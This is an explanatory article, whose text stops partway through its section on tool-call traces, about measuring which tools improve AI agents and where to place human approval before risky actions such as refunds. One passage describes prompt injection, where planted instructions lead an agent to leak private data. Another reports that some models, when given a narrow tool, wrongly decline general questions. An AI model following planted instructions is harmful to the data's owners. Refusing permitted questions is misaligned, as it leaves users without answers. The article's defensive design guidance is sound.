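# Measuring Which Agent Tools Help and Placing Human Checkpoints Before Risky Decisions

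## Agents, their tools and the point where a person decides

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task ends. It acts through tools, which are functions that search, read, write, pay or delete. A team building an agent must decide which tools to give it, which requires a way to find out which ones improve the agent's work. The team must also decide when a person should approve an action before it takes effect. Both decisions depend on a few mechanics that are much the same in every agent.

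OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots and classifiers as agents, because their language models do not control the course of the work. An agent that handles refund requests for an invented online shop does control it. This agent has four tools, which together make up its toolset.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What comes back | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
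| `search_orders` | an email address or order number | matching orders with items, dates and prices | nothing |
| `look_up_policy` | a topic, such as damaged goods | a passage from the shop's refund rules | nothing |
| `search_staff_chat` | search words | messages between employees | nothing |
| `pay_refund` | an order number and an amount | a confirmation from the payment provider | money leaves the shop's account |

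### How the loop runs

The model produces text, including tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to run a named tool with particular inputs. That software, called the harness, also supplies the instructions and tools and enforces permissions. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools; the model returns a tool call; the application runs the matching code; the application sends the output back in a second request; and the model returns either a final answer or more tool calls, in which case the cycle repeats.

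Between the second and third steps, the call has been proposed but not run. At this point, a harness can check the call against a rule, refuse it, or hold it until someone has looked at it.

The loop also needs a way to end. In OpenAI's guide, the usual exits are a reply without a tool call, a final output in a set format, an error, or a maximum number of turns. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent without upper limits can cycle indefinitely and run up costs, so harnesses in commercial use cap the number of steps, the spending and the time.

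### What a tool definition contains, and what it costs

The model has only a tool's definition to go on when it decides whether to call the tool and how. Many agents now get their definitions through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside systems. In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition consists of a unique name, a description in plain language and a schema that lists the expected inputs and their types. A display title, a schema for the output and some labels about the tool's behaviour are optional. For the shop's payment tool, a definition might look like this:

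```json
{
  "name": "pay_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back to the customer. Check the order and the refund policy first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

A tool's inputs determine which mistakes the agent can make. With this definition, the agent can name the wrong order or the wrong amount. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the application already has. One of its examples is a refund function with no inputs for the model to fill in, because the application's code supplies the order number. If the shop's customers started their requests from an order's page, the shop's code could also supply the order number, and the agent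 could no longer pick the wrong order.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to OpenAI, the definitions of callable tools go into the model's instructions, count against that limit and are billed as input. Each tool therefore costs money on every request, including the many in which the agent never calls it. Four short definitions use few tokens, but Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup of 58 tools from five services whose definitions fill about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts.

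Tool results also take up room in the context, usually for the rest of the run. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* compares a tool that returns every contact in an address book, which the model must then read in full, with one that searches for a name and returns the match. In an example from the workplace chat service Slack, a detailed response took 206 tokens and a concise one took 72, but the concise one left out the identifiers that an agent would need for some follow-up calls.

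Zhou and colleagues call the context window the scarcest shared resource in an agent system, since tool descriptions compete for space with stored memories, instructions and the model's own reasoning. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* warns that a long run with many tools can use up the window before the task is finished. Developers can save space by loading tool definitions only when the model searches for them, or by deleting old results from the history. But loading on demand adds a step, because the model has to find the right tool before it can use it.

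### One request from start to finish

A customer writes to the shop that her coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The harness sends the model its instructions, the four tool definitions, her message and the email address from her account. The model returns a call to `search_orders` with that address. The harness runs the search and passes back two orders: number 20418, a grinder for €84, and number 20397, a bigger grinder for €129, bought two weeks earlier.

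The model then calls `look_up_policy` for damaged goods, which returns a passage allowing a full refund within 30 days of delivery. Next it searches the staff chat for the grinder's name and gets a dozen messages. In one, an employee mentions a batch with weak lids and suggests sending a spare lid first. This search might save the shop a refund, or it might lead the agent to treat an employee's passing remark as policy. One run cannot show whether the search helped, so researchers compare many runs with and without a tool, an experiment they call an ablation.

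In this run, the model decides on a refund and calls `pay_refund` with order 20418 and the amount 84. The harness forwards the payment and returns the confirmation. The model then writes a short reply to the customer, and the loop ends because the reply contains no tool call. The full record of the run, called the trace, contains the reasoning, tool calls, results and final output.

If the model had picked order 20397, the call would have been well formed, the payment provider would have accepted it, and the customer would have received a €129 refund for a grinder that works.

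### Reading, writing and undoing

The shop's first three tools only read information, while the fourth makes changes. A mistake in a reading tool doesn't itself harm the shop's records or finances, but it can influence a later call that does. OpenAI's guide makes the same distinction between data tools, which fetch information, and action tools, which update records or send messages.

When an action changes something, it matters a great deal whether anyone can reverse it. An employee who finds a wrong note on a customer's record can correct it in seconds. An irreversible action, such as a payment, a sent message or a deletion, is one that nobody can undo, or only with great difficulty. The shop can ask the customer to return €129, but someone has to write to her and she has to agree. Reversibility depends on the surrounding system as much as on the tool. If the shop collected its refunds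 and sent them to the payment provider at six each evening, any refund would be easy to cancel before then. The agent's closing reply is also irreversible, because once the customer has read that a refund is on its way, the shop has made a promise. This is easy to overlook because none of the four tools sends the reply.

OpenAI suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it reads or writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. In a blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe four labels that a developer can attach to a tool. The labels show whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether it is safe to call again with the same inputs, and whether it reaches outside parties. A tool without labels counts as the worst case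 on all four.

The labels fit the shop imperfectly. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so a developer could fairly mark `pay_refund` as non-destructive even though the money is gone. The label about repeated calls is more useful, because if the confirmation gets lost and the harness tries again, the shop may pay twice. The labels are only hints, which an untrustworthy supplier can falsify, and the post advises leaving firm guarantees to network controls or an isolated environment for running the tools.

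Reading tools can also be harmful in some combinations. The same post discusses programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls some of the content can plant instructions in it, and the model may follow them and send the private data out. The refund agent meets all three conditions because it can read the staff chat, takes in whatever customers write, and replies to them. Removing `search_staff_chat` would leave it with less private data to leak.

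### Three forms of human checkpoint

A human checkpoint is a point where the system stops and a person must approve, change or reject an action before it takes effect. Zhou and colleagues find three patterns in common use: approval before the action, review after it, and escalation when a warning sign appears. With the mistaken €129 refund, approval could stop the payment, review could catch the mistake only after the money was sent, and escalation would involve a person only if a warning sign appeared.

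When approval comes before the action, the harness holds the call to `pay_refund` and shows it to an employee. No money has moved, so she can still reject the refund or correct the order number and the amount. If the screen shows only "order 20397, €129", the proposal looks like any other refund. She has a fair chance of seeing that the agent chose the wrong grinder if the screen also shows the customer's complaint and both orders. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before the call and that a person always be able to deny it. Here, the inputs alone would not have been enough to reveal the mistake. Approval also makes every customer wait, including those whose refund was correct.

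In a review after the action, the agent pays first, and an employee goes through the list of refunds and their traces the next morning. She sees more than an approver would, because the run is complete and she can read the reply that went out. But the €129 has already left the account. She can ask for it back, or change the instructions so that the agent asks customers which grinder they mean, though this protects only later refunds. By the strict definition, such a review is not a checkpoint, because the action has already taken effect. It becomes one if the harness keeps the result provisional. If payments wait for the six o'clock batch, an employee who reads the list at five can remove the wrong one, provided that the reply to the customer is held too.

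Escalation lets the agent work alone until some condition is met, then stops it and calls a person. OpenAI names two kinds of condition: the agent has failed too many times, or the action is sensitive, irreversible or costly, such as a large refund. Zhou and colleagues add low model confidence. The employee now sees few cases, each with a reason attached, and can prevent as much in those as an approver could, but nothing in the rest. If the shop escalates refunds above €150, the mistaken €129 refund goes through unseen. A rule that stops the agent whenever two orders match the complaint would have caught it, but only if someone had thought to write that rule beforehand.

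These forms can be combined. A shop might require approval for large refunds and review a sample of the small ones afterwards. The sensible boundary between large and small depends largely on what a wrong refund costs compared with a minute of an employee's time. The approval step can also be in the tool itself instead of the harness, an option included in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guidance page from the software security non-profit OWASP. `pay_refund` would then wait for an employee no matter which agent called it.

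### Where the two questions meet

An agent's tools determine which risky actions it can take. If the shop removes `pay_refund`, the agent can still find the order and draft a recommendation, but it cannot pay the wrong amount, and no payment call needs approval. An employee makes every payment instead. OWASP advises developers to give an agent only the tools it needs. The framework in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers both limits on agents' access to tools and checkpoints that require human approval. Removing a tool prevents an action only if the agent can't perform it with another tool. An agent that can run arbitrary code on a machine holding the payment provider's password may be able to pay refunds without a refund tool.

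A tool can be restricted instead of removed. The shop could cap `pay_refund` at the price of the order, or let it issue only store credit, which an employee can cancel until the customer spends it. Each restriction leaves fewer possible mistakes for a checkpoint to catch.

Traces, the records of past runs, help answer both which tools are useful and where a person should decide. To decide whether refunds need approval, the shop has to know how often the agent proposes a wrong one, and it can look for this in the traces. They also show which calls helped, which is needed for measures such as tool efficiency, the share of calls that raise the chance of solving the task. But the shop can't find the number of wrong refunds by counting the errors in a log. Anthropic recommends recording tool errors along with running times, numbers of calls and tokens, and a tool error here is a call that failed,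 perhaps because of a malformed date. The €129 refund did not fail, so it appears in the trace as a success. It counts as an error only when a person compares it with the customer's message and marks it as wrong.

The rate of wrong refunds also depends on which tools the agent has. If the shop drops the staff-chat search, the agent may propose fewer wrong refunds because it no longer picks up stray remarks, or more because it misses the warning about weak lids. Last month's traces give the error rate with the old toolset, so the shop may need to review any checkpoint it based on that rate.

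## Experiments that add or remove tools

To find out whether the staff-chat search helps its refund agent, the shop can run the same requests with and without it. It collects a few hundred past requests for which an employee has written down the right outcome, either which order to refund and how much, or that no refund is due. The agent handles all of them with its four tools, then again with the three that remain when the search is removed. Before each run, the shop restores its order records to the same state and connects `pay_refund` to a dummy payment provider so that no money moves.

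Everything else should stay the same between the two versions, including the model, the limits on steps and spending, and the scoring rule. If the instructions tell the agent to check the staff chat, that line has to be removed when the chat tool is, or the agent may waste steps looking for something it doesn't have. Tools that are essential to the task have to stay. For this reason, the debugging agent in *Eta Given Delta* (2026) kept its file-editing tools in an ablation that cut off its access to logs, chat and tickets.

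Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Running each request several times shows how much the results vary, but it doesn't replace testing more requests. If the shop runs each of 30 requests ten times, it learns a lot about those 30 but rather little about the ones that will arrive next month.

The shop then compares the results for each request with and without the staff chat. It learns little about the chat from requests that succeed with both toolsets or fail with both, and more from those where the result changes. Pairing the runs removes noise caused by differences in difficulty between requests and gives the shop a short list of traces to read. If the agent gets a request right without the staff chat and wrong with it, the trace may show that the agent mistook an employee's remark for policy.

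### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of requests without the tool and 75% with it. A five-point gain would matter to most shops, but it takes a surprisingly large experiment to see it. The standard formula for the number of independent runs with each toolset, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so 5% of experiments on tools that make no difference will produce a false alarm. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With 0.70 and 0.75, n comes to about 1,250 runs per toolset, or 2,500 in all. Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290 runs per toolset, and telling 70% from 90%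 takes about 60.

Pairing, which means running each request once with the tool and once without it, can reduce these numbers considerably. If 10% of requests succeed only with the staff chat and another 5% succeed only without it, the net gain is again five points, but about 470 paired requests give the same power. The saving depends on how often the two runs have the same outcome. If they matched no more often than chance, pairing would save nothing.

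Rare mistakes are harder to study than common ones. If removing a tool raised the share of wrong refunds from 2% to 3%, the shop would need about 3,800 independent runs per toolset to detect the increase. An ablation big enough to show that a tool improves the success rate may therefore be far too small to show that the tool is safe.

Many published ablations are smaller than any of the above. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026), an experiment on simulated robot control, ran each configuration 20 times per task. On one task, adding a saved plan raised the model GPT-OSS-120B from 8 successes to 10, or from 40% to 50%. The paper describes such results as indicative trends and claims no statistical significance, which seems about right.

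### The tool-use tax

Even a tool that works perfectly can lower an agent's score, because the model has to decide to call it, write the call in the right format and use the reply. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this loss the tool-use tax and try to measure it.

The researchers added distracting sentences to word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic questions. One problem asks how many hair clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The added sentences might describe other people selling clips elsewhere, or report vague rumours about Natalia's sales. Each question had five versions, including the original. Three models answered them under four conditions, each of which added one part of the tool-use process.

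| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in text, with no tool | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
| It follows the tool-calling format, still with no tool | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| It can call a tool that returns nothing useful | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| It can call a working calculator | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |

Subtracting each score from the one below it splits the total change into three parts. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, the format costs 0.60 points, the "protocol" of calling a tool costs 54.20, and the calculator's actual answers win back 21.44:

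−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36

The model scored 33 points lower with a calculator than without one, and the larger models scored 15.64 and 14.12 points lower. Each score is based on about 2,500 answers, so gaps this large are not due to chance.

The calculator also helped the models solve few problems that they couldn't solve alone. Zhang and colleagues found 673 cases that Qwen3-4B got right with the working calculator and wrong with the useless one. It had also got 603 of these (89.6%) right when reasoning only in text. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share was 95.4%. They conclude that a tool which duplicates what a model can already do brings little benefit to offset the drawbacks of calling it.

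That conclusion is plausible, but the 54 points are a poor measure of the protocol's overhead. In the condition meant to isolate the protocol, the tool returns nothing useful, yet the printed prompt for the tool-using agent instructs the model to send all arithmetic through the calculator and not do any itself. The experiment therefore measures how a small model performs when its instructions make it depend on a broken calculator, not the overhead of calling a working one.

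This is hard to see from the decomposition because its three parts always add up to the total, with each intermediate score added once and subtracted once. If the broken calculator had been less disruptive and had left Qwen3-4B at 60%, the decomposition would have attributed a loss of about 25 points to the protocol and about 8 to the working calculator, and the total would still be −33. The total is a real difference between two agents, but the share attributed to the protocol depends on the dummy tool that the researchers chose.

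In another condition in the same paper, the agent still had to call the tool, but the tool returned the correct final answer. Qwen3-4B scored 89.20%, slightly more than it did without a tool, and Qwen3-32B scored 93.40%. Evidently neither model had much trouble calling the tool and copying its answer, though this is an easy test because the tool does the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. GPT-4.1-mini, however, scored only 82.24%, more than eight points below its score without a tool. This is the paper's best evidence that calling a tool can itself lower accuracy.

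The prompts also differ in when they ask for reasoning. The model without tools is asked to think step by step before writing anything else, while the tool agent is asked for a final answer first and a brief explanation afterwards. Qwen3-4B made only 1.4 tool calls per question on average, and in 58% of its failures it had not done enough calculation steps to reach the answer. It may therefore have lost points mainly because it stopped too soon and reasoned too little. A remedy that Zhang and colleagues tested is consistent with this explanation. They trained a small classifier that can send the agent back for another tool call when it is about to answer. On a separate set of test questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12%, and prompting the model to reason in words before the extra call raised it to 74.88%. The same remedies closed only about 5% of the gap for GPT-4.1-mini.

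On the original questions, which had no distracting sentences, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% alone and 51.2% with the calculator. That gap is wider than in any of the distracted versions, so the distracting sentences don't explain it, although the paper presents it as a problem of noisy input.

These results also come from small or older models doing sums they can do in text. Under the same conditions on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the full agent had tools for searching and reading sentences and trailed plain reasoning by only 0.62 to 2.47 points. For the refund agent, the results suggest that a calculator for adding two prices would probably be a mistake, especially if the instructions force the agent to use it. They don't suggest that tools hurt in general. An order search, for example, retrieves a customer's orders, which the model cannot otherwise know.

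### Tools the agent doesn't need

A tool can affect the agent even if the agent never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Get in the Way* with 500 pairs of questions from ten fields, each of which had one tool. The weather tool, for instance, looked up current conditions. One question in the pair required the tool (what is the weather in Paris?), and the other needed only general knowledge of the same subject (which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather?).

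Six models answered the general-knowledge questions first without any tool and then with the unneeded tool available. Nobody told them whether to use it. They got 98.2% right without the tool and 63.5% with it available.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool present | Runs in which it called the tool | Correct, tool present and instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
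| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Pointless calls explain part of the loss for Llama, which called the tool in three out of four runs. They can't explain much of the 76-point loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which hardly ever called the tool. In one case, it correctly named the anemometer without a tool, but with the weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues think some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may talk about. Losses were greatest when the tool was closely related to the question but couldn't answer it. For example, scores on indefinite integrals were especially low when the model had a tool for definite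 integrals.

The models differed widely. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were barely affected, and the small changes in their scores could be chance. GPT-OSS 20B is an open model of modest size, so the problem doesn't simply disappear as models get more capable. The average loss was a third of answers, but a team's own model might lose none or three quarters.

To remedy this, the researchers added a four-sentence instruction saying that tools are optional, do not limit the model's general knowledge, and are for questions that need them, and that the model should otherwise answer directly. The average rose to 88.0%. On questions that did need the tool, the effect varied by model. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool in 72.4% of cases, down from 94.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, while Llama's rose from 35.0% to 87.2%. The instruction therefore needs testing with the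 model the team uses, both on questions that need the tool and on questions that don't.

An earlier, successful tool call in the same conversation was a less reliable fix. After such a call, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool was added, but they got 232 questions wrong that they had still been answering correctly. For some models these changes nearly cancelled out, so the average stayed stable even though many individual answers changed. This is another reason to compare runs question by question.

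In this experiment, each model answered each question only once per condition, some questions repeat, and one of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged all the answers, including its own. These weaknesses could not plausibly explain the fall from 99% to 23%. A more serious doubt is how closely quiz questions resemble an agent's work. The developer of a weather service may be happy for it to decline questions about anything else, and it is not unreasonable for a model to decline them on that assumption. The corresponding risk for the refund agent is that it tells a customer who asks how to clean her grinder that it handles only refunds.

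Paturi and colleagues tested one tool at a time, but agents used in business often have dozens. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents with large toolsets, includes an experiment that added increasing numbers of irrelevant tools. Several models completed fewer tasks as the number of tools grew.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) includes tests with a newer one, GPT-6-Luna, on menus averaging 53 tools, of which about 13 were useful and 40 were "blockers", variants added to make the choice harder. The paper's method lets the agent try tools in separate branches of the work and adopt what succeeds. With it, GPT-6-Luna reached 88% even with the blockers, more than a standard agent given only the useful tools. Because the comparison changes both the method and the menu, it doesn't estimate how much surplus tools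 hurt a newer model's performance. But it does suggest that a better harness can make up for a crowded menu. The method requires extra attempts, which would be harmless with a search tool but expensive with `pay_refund`.

### Where tools helped

In the experiments so far, the models could manage without the tools. Web agents have a harder job because, by default, they operate a website as a person would, by clicking and typing. A single tool call can replace a long series of clicks. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without tools in three existing web-agent systems. It used the WebArena benchmark, which consists of tasks on imitation shops, forums and other sites.

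Hybrid-Agent's tools were programming interfaces written by people, 437 per website on average. In the other two systems, SkillWeaver and WALT, language models wrote the tools by recording and packaging sequences of clicks. SkillWeaver had 88 tools per website, made mainly by GPT-4o, and WALT had 8, apparently made by GPT-5-mini. The table gives the share of WebArena tasks each system completed without and then with the tools.

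| Model | Hybrid-Agent | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 52.9% → 50.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 46.2% → 46.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 24.4% → 28.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 26.2% → 42.7% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 44.5% → 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% |

The human-made tools helped every model, by 12 to 20 points. The model-written tools had mixed effects. According to Lou and colleagues, they reliably help only models that are clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. When the team had GPT-5 write the tools for one website in each of the two systems, GPT-5-mini improved on both. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model, improved regardless of who wrote the tools.

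The general idea makes sense, since a recorded routine can include only what its author knew how to do, but many of the differences that support it are small. With fewer than 800 tasks, changes of one or two points in either direction could easily be noise. It is safer to conclude that the model-written tools did not visibly help GPT-5 than that they harmed it.

The gains in the Hybrid-Agent column would look less impressive in a better system. GPT-5 with Hybrid-Agent's tools completed 49.9% of the tasks, a smaller share than it completed in WALT without tools. Hybrid-Agent gave its models only the text of each page, while the other two systems also supplied screenshots. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots to Hybrid-Agent on two of the websites, the benefit of the tools shrank from 10.9 points to 6.0 on the administration pages of an online shop, and from 18.8 to 16.0 on a forum. An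 ablation measures a tool's value inside one particular agent, and that value may fall when another part of the agent improves.

The number of tools had little to do with how much they helped. SkillWeaver's agents never called a large share of their available tools, many of which carried out a long and very specific task. Lou and colleagues recommend simpler tools that perform a fixed operation and combine well, leaving judgement to the model. They also found that strong models could use some routines better as written advice than as tools. When they translated SkillWeaver's tools into plain-language instructions, GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the tools or with neither, but GPT-5-nano did not.

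Adding tools increased token use in all three systems, most of all in Hybrid-Agent, which has a very large library. Only WALT's agents needed fewer steps. Hybrid-Agent needed more because it had to find a suitable tool and read about it before using it. A team might still accept the extra tokens and steps for a gain of 13 points.

Another result from the same paper shows why it is necessary to remove tools instead of just watching the agent use them. In WALT, the agent completed 56.3% of the tasks in which it called no tool and 32.1% of those in which it called two or more. This is probably because hard tasks lead to more calls, rather than because calling tools lowers the agent's chances. Running the same tasks with and without the tools controls for task difficulty, and the overall difference in that comparison is tiny.

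Removing tools can also improve one measure of success while worsening another. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate cyberattacks, tested agents with all their tools, then without those that perform part of the detection, such as one that lists risky users, and finally with only tools for querying data. In one of two configurations, the share of true attack traces that the agent found fell from 0.87 to 0.84 and then 0.81, while the share of its reported traces that were correct rose from 0.64 to 0.69 and then fell to 0.66. Results in the other configuration were similar. Whether the detection tools are worth having depends on whether a missed trace is worse than a false alarm, which a success rate does not measure.

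### What companies found when they cut tools

Companies that build agents have also published comparisons, usually in blog posts with few details. Their results are worth considering because they come from real products, but the experiments are much less rigorous than those in the research papers.

The best-known experiment comes from Vercel, a web hosting company whose staff use an internal agent called d0 to ask questions about company data. The agent turns their questions into queries in SQL, a database language. According to Vercel's post *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, the old agent had 17 specialised tools, for jobs such as looking up table structures or checking a query's syntax. Vercel replaced nearly all of them with one tool that runs commands in bash, a general-purpose command line, so that the agent could search and read the files documenting the data. The post describes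 the new agent as having a single tool, but the code in the post lists two, because the agent kept the tool that runs SQL queries.

The old agent succeeded on four of five test questions and the new one on all five, which Vercel reports as an improvement from 80% to 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would still get all five right about a third of the time, so the test can't show any difference in success. The reductions in average time, from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, and in tokens, from about 102,000 to 61,000, are more convincing. But Vercel's efficiency figures don't fully agree. It reports that the old agent averaged about 12 steps per question, but also describes a failed attempt that took 100 steps, which alone would bring the average over five questions to at least 20. The reported average may leave that attempt out.

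It is also hard to say what caused the improvement, because Vercel dropped elaborate prompts and hand-written code for selecting information along with the tools. Vercel warns in the post that the new design works only because its data files were already clear and well organised.

A month later, a second test gave a very different result for bash. Vercel published it as *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, a guest article by Ankur Goyal, founder of the testing company Braintrust. Goyal gave agents questions about bug reports and proposed code changes from GitHub. The agent with SQL answered 100% of the questions correctly at a cost of $0.51. The agent with bash answered 52.7% correctly for $3.34, and an agent with only simple tools for searching and reading files answered 63.0% correctly for $3.89.

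The testers then read the traces and found several problems with the experiment. Some bash commands were timing out because of a technical fault with large numbers of files. Five questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, and a data-loading bug had shifted some results by one. After corrections, the gap between SQL and bash "narrowed considerably", though the article gives no new figures in its text. The 52.7% accuracy reported for bash predates these corrections and is out of date.

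The agent with both bash and SQL was the most reliable. It often ran an SQL query and then checked the answer by searching the files, using about twice as many tokens as the agent with SQL alone. The two posts agree more than they seem to, because Vercel's slimmed-down d0 also had both tools. The two published versions of the article differ on how the checking helped. According to the version on Vercel's site, it helped improve accuracy and expose faults in the test. In the version on Braintrust's site, Goyal (2026) credits it only with exposing the faults.

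GitHub cut the default tool list for Copilot Chat, its coding assistant in the code editor VS Code, from 40 tools to 13 and moved most of the others into groups that the model can open when it needs them. With the shorter list, the share of tasks that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved on coding benchmarks including SWE-Lancer was 2 to 5 percentage points higher. In a live test with users, complete answers arrived 400 milliseconds sooner on average.

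The gain of two to five points is in the range where sample size matters most, and GitHub doesn't say how many runs it made. GitHub also introduced a new method for choosing tools at the same time as the shorter list. Its post first credits the gain to the changes together, and later to the shorter list alone. GitHub picked the 13 tools partly based on performance data. If that data came from the same benchmarks, the benchmark gain would overstate what users can expect. The live test avoids this problem, but it measured speed, not whether the answers were right.

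### Tools that overlap

Most ablations remove one tool at a time, which can be badly misleading when two tools do the same job. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks with search tool A, search tool B, or both, and on 30% with neither. Removing either tool alone doesn't change the success rate, because the agent switches to the other, so both tools appear worthless. Removing both lowers the success rate from 60% to 30%.

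The reverse happens with tools that need each other. The refund agent needs one tool to find the order and another to pay the refund. Suppose it completes 60% of refunds with both tools and none with only one. Removing either tool lowers the completion rate by 60 points, so adding the two drops makes the tools appear to be worth 120 points together, twice what they actually achieve.

The Shapley value is a way to divide credit fairly. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper on cooperative games, in which players must divide what they earn together. Applied to tools, the method starts with an agent that has none, adds them one by one, and measures how much each raises the success rate. Because the result depends on the order in which tools are added, each tool's value is its average over all possible orders.

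With the two search tools there are only two orders:

| Order | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.3 | 0 |
| B first, then A | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two values add up to 0.3, which is what the pair achieves together. For the order search and the refund tool, the same method gives 0.3 each, and these add up to the correct 0.6. In general, where v(S) is the success rate with toolset S and n is the number of tools, the value of tool i is:

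φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every toolset S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the tools in S come before i, and the second is what i adds at that point.

The drawback is the number of toolsets to test. Two tools make 4 possible toolsets and the shop's four tools make 16, but the 17 tools of Vercel's old agent make 131,072, each of which would need hundreds of runs. *AgentSHAP* (2025) therefore estimates the values from a random sample of toolsets. It scores tools by their contribution to the agent's response to a single prompt, so a team would still have to average over many tasks to judge a whole toolset. Sampling reduces the number of toolsets to test, but each success rate still varies by chance, as in any other ablation.

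A Shapley value is also easy to misuse. Tool A's 0.15 is its share of the credit and doesn't predict what happens when A is removed. Removing A alone leaves the success rate unchanged, while removing it after B lowers the rate by 0.3. A team that deleted every tool with a value below 0.2 would delete both search tools and lose the full 30 points. To decide what to keep, it would do better to test the toolsets it might use: neither search tool, each one alone, and both. Those four success rates would show that either tool is enough by itself, so the team could keep whichever is cheaper to run.

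## Records of tool calls and the changes made from them

An ablation takes hundreds of runs per toolset, and its result doesn't show why a tool helped or hurt. Traces take much less work to collect because the harness already writes one for every request. From a month of traces, the shop can work out how often the refund agent called each tool, how many calls failed, how long calls took, and how much text they returned. With more effort, it can also check whether the agent chose the right tool and used the result. These figures help find faults, but they are much less reliable for measuring a tool's value.

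### Calls, errors, time and tokens

If the agent calls `look_up_policy` five times in one request, the tool may be returning too little text per call. Anthropic recommends checking page sizes and token limits when a log contains many redundant calls. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on making agents use fewer calls, a judge model marks a call as redundant if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighbouring one. The largest source of savings was repeated calls, whose inputs and results closely match those of an earlier call. A harness can find exact repeats without a judge, but some repeats are useful. For example, an agent may search a customer's orders again after a refund to check that the payment went through.

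There is no correct number of calls to compare the count with. In *ET-Agent* (2026), runs that answered the same question correctly differed widely in how many calls they made. Low counts are especially easy to misread. Suppose the shop adds a tool that looks up safety recalls, and the agent calls it in one request out of 200. That call may be the most valuable of the month if it stops the agent from sending a spare lid for a grinder that can catch fire.

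The count can also be wrong. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that the "tool_calls" metric in verl 0.9.0, a program for training language models, measures elapsed seconds, not calls. The researchers built their own counter, but at first they put it in a function that the grading software also used, so it counted the grader's calls along with the agent's.

A tool's error rate is the share of its calls that fail. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) measures the outcome of retries separately, because an unreliable tool and an agent that recovers badly need different fixes. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, finds errors by searching tool results for keywords. It treats the resulting error rate as a lower bound, since the search misses calls that run normally but do the wrong thing,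 such as the mistaken €129 refund.

In a worked example from Anthropic's *Tool evaluation* (2025), an agent solved all eight calculation problems, although 14 of its 22 calculator calls failed, according to its own summaries. Anthropic had deliberately left the calculator's description blank. To find the acidity of a solution, the agent tried six ways of requesting a logarithm, none of which the calculator supported, and eventually wrote out a series by hand. A team looking only at the answers would see no problem with this tool. The 64% error rate suggests that the missing description was a cause, and the agent's feedback included a request for a list of supported functions.

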